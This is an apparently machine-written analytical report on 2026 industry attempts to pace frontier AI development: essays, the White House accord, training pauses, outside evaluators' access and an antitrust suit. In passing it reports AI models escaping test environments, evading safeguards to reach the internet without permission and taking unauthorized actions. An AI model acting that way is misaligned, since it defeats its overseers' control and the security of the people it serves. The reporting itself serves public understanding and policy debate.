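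Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help if officials don't enforce the rules they already have. Her view has some support from UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which found that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national authorities that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

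Those who consider enforcement excessive can point to how little harm some incidents did. Claude's false tip did not waste police time, and the Government Accountability Office conceded that much of the information in the attack plans was already on the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI must still answer to the FTC, the White House and Congress about overlapping sets of incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The companies pay lawyers and engineers to answer these demands with money that could have gone into safety work. Clayton says he wants companies to keep the government informed without "holding people back".

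The evidence supports the first complaint better, at least on the size of penalties, but the second is more convincing about who bears the burden. Developers that investigate their own systems and publish their findings give officials the most material, so they can face more questions than rivals that do neither. Larger fines alone would worsen this imbalance. Regular inspections of every frontier developer would spread the burden more evenly and also reach companies that stay silent.

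The Commission defends its record by saying that it wants better services, not punishment for its own sake, and that its decisions must hold up in court. It recently closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised changes such as making illegal content easier to report. Settlements like this can improve a company's conduct sooner than a long court case. But a developer that expects to settle can neglect safety until it is investigated, then fix the problem and keep what it saved, while its more careful rivals will have paid for safety all along.

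## The attempt to slow frontier development together since July 2026

In the second half of 2026, several leading companies looked for a way to slow frontier development together. Much of the backlash that followed was against the attempt itself.

### From an employees' letter to a presidential accord

Anthropic and OpenAI started from different positions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

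On 28 July, employees of leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the letter as describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, but treats it as a statement by the labs themselves. The difference matters because employees can't commit their employers to a delay.

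Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps:

1. Companies admit independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks safety cooperation with China but keeps its export controls.

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis all expressed support soon afterwards. Only Altman added a specific commitment, to let evaluators into OpenAI. Hassabis could no longer slow Google's models himself. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced him as head of the lab in August.

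Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary while pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. His position is compatible with companies holding back models individually, but not with a joint commitment to do so.

Governments were more hostile. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese critics had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei, as Tom's Hardware notes, openly hoped in his essay to widen the American lead.

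Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Meta could sign despite Zuckerberg's objection because the accord doesn't limit how fast any company develops AI. Nvidia's signature adds little restraint at the frontier because it mainly sells chips to the other signatories. No Chinese developer signed.

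### The proposals of November

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, set out what a US law should contain. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it.
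- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit models, and the authorities can block a model that poses unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency can extend the wait.
- The authorities can halt training or release if a model's safeguards don't match its abilities.

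The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. People would have time to study a new model before it helped design another.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before their systems crossed each successive threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI also wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals.

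Any such limit needs a measure that works across companies. Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that he published the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. This figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next piece rose from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it.

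Perplexity is harder to manipulate than a list of safety procedures, but the companies split text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their scores may not be comparable. Perplexity also doesn't measure abilities that a model gains after pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up

| Start | Developer | What it held back | What it still released |
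|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until the end of the month | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models for several weeks, and new product features | Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December |
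| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November |

The first three sets of measures followed security failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links OpenAI's August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) gives a similar reason for Anthropic's pause. In September, another OpenAI model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A company has good reasons of its own to stop training while it fixes a security failure, so these pauses are little evidence of whether it would sacrifice its own interests for other people's safety.

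Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to product work. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, but it gives no figure. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December, at most about two months after OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz reviewed it then in *AI #197* and found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

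Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But the delay is hard for outsiders to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. The article still argues that the company postponed something, because Anthropic's October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

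A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead, but the real loss is smaller because Anthropic continued research on a smaller scale, which Amodei concedes will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic says it also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, a longer delay that drew much less attention. Investors didn't obviously mind the six-week pause. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes.

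Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it doesn't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. If a company trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12 percent of the time between models, while a 60- to 90-day wait would cover between half and three-quarters. The company could keep using its previous model during the wait, so it would lose only the advantage of the newer one.

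### How much the evaluators can see

Evaluators could tell the public which companies keep their promises, but Anthropic and OpenAI signed very different agreements with their evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes OpenAI's.

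| Developer | Evaluator | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with desks, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | METR | Whatever the two sides agree | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
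| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four months inside the company | OpenAI can withhold information and choose which staff to make available |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Nothing beyond those |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | "Deep access" to models and systems | Not specified |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the employee-like access that both developers promised. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to those redactions. The right to publish matters at least as much as access, because customers and officials can react only to what they learn. According to CNA, Reuters reported that both developers sought significant control over publication out of concern for their trade secrets.

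Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but several AI safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that OpenAI chose credible evaluators without being forced to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention. The accord may therefore have lowered expectations by giving OpenAI an easier standard.

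Good access is also of limited use without enough time and staff. When METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, its small team initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually six. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### What other developers did in the same months

Google was speeding up. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of them Neon, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker. In a Financial Times interview published on the same day as the two essays, Kavukcuoglu credited the faster pace to recursive self-improvement. He seems to have meant that AI systems help to develop their successors, since he also said that human oversight would remain essential. Anthropic also practises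 this limited form of recursive self-improvement, but Google didn't announce a waiting period. Al Bayan, which carried the interview in Arabic, reports that he described reaching artificial general intelligence first as the company's fixed compass.

Google might have released the same models at the same time even if neither rival had paused anything, so it may not have taken advantage of their pauses. Kavukcuoglu also said that the company had chosen the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, in the spring, before anybody had proposed slowing down together. Google was then trying to catch up after years of trailing Anthropic and OpenAI.

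The other companies' releases are also hard to read as responses to the September appeal. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that anyone can download, on 10 August, according to Hindustan Times, and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, according to 9to5Mac. The Chinese company Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models for download in September, SiliconANGLE reported, but it must have begun developing them well before Amodei's essay. Downloadable models do weaken other companies' restraint in one respect, because their makers can't withdraw them if a danger emerges later.

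### The lawsuit against slowing down

On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products.

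A claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act needs an agreement. A company that slows down alone doesn't violate it, even if its customers get a worse product. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a government waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

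The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves that competition is too dangerous, as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when it rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

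The case is weakest on whether the companies agreed to slow down. Supporting an essay doesn't commit a company to a limit, and the companies kept releasing models. Google sped up, which would be odd if it had agreed to slow down. The court had apparently not ruled on the theory by early December.

Even so, the suit could discourage companies from cooperating, because each one that supported cooperation now risks a penalty. Meta, whose chief executive spoke against a joint slowdown, isn't a defendant. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. If a slowdown reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion after tripling.

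It also makes conditional promises riskier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is sustained by expectations. The obvious way for a developer to create them is to announce that it will slow down if others do, and the plaintiffs would call that announcement an offer.

Sharing safety information carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped, Anthropic can fix the same weakness and the two still compete on speed. If they agree to postpone their next models, customers lose some of that competition, as the law firm Holland & Knight warned. OpenAI only shared information when it published its perplexity scores. Pachocki's proposal would go further by setting a common limit based on those scores, which would restrict what each company could build.

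Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. The companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term accused the companies of using safety to protect their position from competitors.

### Whether the plan favours the companies that proposed it

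David Sacks makes the same accusation when he calls Amodei's proposed rules regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it should restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules only companies with large legal teams could follow would let the incumbents "close the club behind them" (in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase). He also thinks that Amodei, despite saying a great deal about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

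The rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so a video start-up would presumably be exempt. But a challenger about to catch up with the established companies would need auditors, resident evaluators and permission to continue, all of which those companies would already have.

The waiting period less clearly favors the leader, because the company whose new model improves most on its old one loses the most by waiting, and that will often be the leader. But the leading companies could still gain as a group, since each loses less by waiting if its rivals must wait too. In Gan's model, a common limit on speed raises the labs' joint payoff and lowers the risk of catastrophe. So a rule that benefits incumbents may not be bad for everyone else.

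Amodei's requests on other points are more informative. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits as long as it followed the federal rules. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes Amodei opposing both. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to pay for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with every regulation. The request for a broad antitrust exemption fits the suspicion of self-interest better, so its critics have a stronger case than critics of the proposed law.

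Others think the plan does too little. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but asks who would decide whether a risk report was good enough. As an example of how companies could game such reports, he notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 but treats a separate document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one.

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei has said only that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That reason would no longer apply if those states paused too. His other reasons would still apply, namely that AI will bring great benefits and that careful developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no good argument for the second claim.

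### Whether only a law can bind everyone

Amodei concludes that companies will all comply only if the law requires them to. Events since July support his conclusion when it comes to limiting the speed of development. No company has accepted a limit that would still bind it if its rivals went faster, the accord doesn't contain one, and an agreement to create one might be illegal.

They support him less on other measures. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same day as Anthropic, though no law required it, and later published sensitive data about its models. This resembles the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes. But OpenAI could match Anthropic's promise with a short post, and when it had to admit evaluators, it offered less. Voluntary action seems to spread disclosure reasonably well, but measures that delay a valuable model probably need a law.

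A US law would still not cover every developer. Congress can make a Chinese developer follow American rules when it sells in the United States, but not when it trains a model in China. It also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei answers that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as export controls, and that its lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. He says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that, and the leading companies would have to wait again after each large advance.

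Politics is the more immediate obstacle. Even with the Democrats' coming majorities in Congress, a bill will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors, so a law that takes two years to pass could come too late to do what he wants.

### Testing the five links in a few months

Google would be a free-rider if it were cutting back on safety to release models quickly, but outsiders could see only the speed of its releases. METR's access to Anthropic can't help show whether Google was cutting back, because evaluators reveal most about the companies that invite them in.

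There was plenty of backlash, but little of it was against companies for failing to slow down. The lawsuit and most of the political criticism targeted the companies that wanted to slow down. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day, but Al Bayan attributes this to investors' doubts about its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. Customers rewarded companies for moving fast. Kavukcuoglu said that Neon had set daily records for use and that people move quickly to a product that works better, though he wouldn't give numbers.

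No evidence suggests that Google has lost more than it has gained by going faster. No holdout has clearly changed course under pressure either. The companies that paused in August and September did so after their own accidents, when fear of another accident, bad publicity and official inquiries all gave them reason to pause. These causes overlap too much to separate over four months, and nobody knows what the same companies would have done without the letter, the essays or the accord.

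The evidence on whether developers keep cooperating is the most encouraging but also the least complete. Anthropic announced its longest training delay while Google was catching up, and it says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment by January. However, pretraining is an early stage, so a delay that began in November affects a model that customers might not have seen for months anyway. Customers have not yet had to choose between a late Claude and a rival's newer model, so Anthropic has not yet had to maintain a delay while they make that choice.
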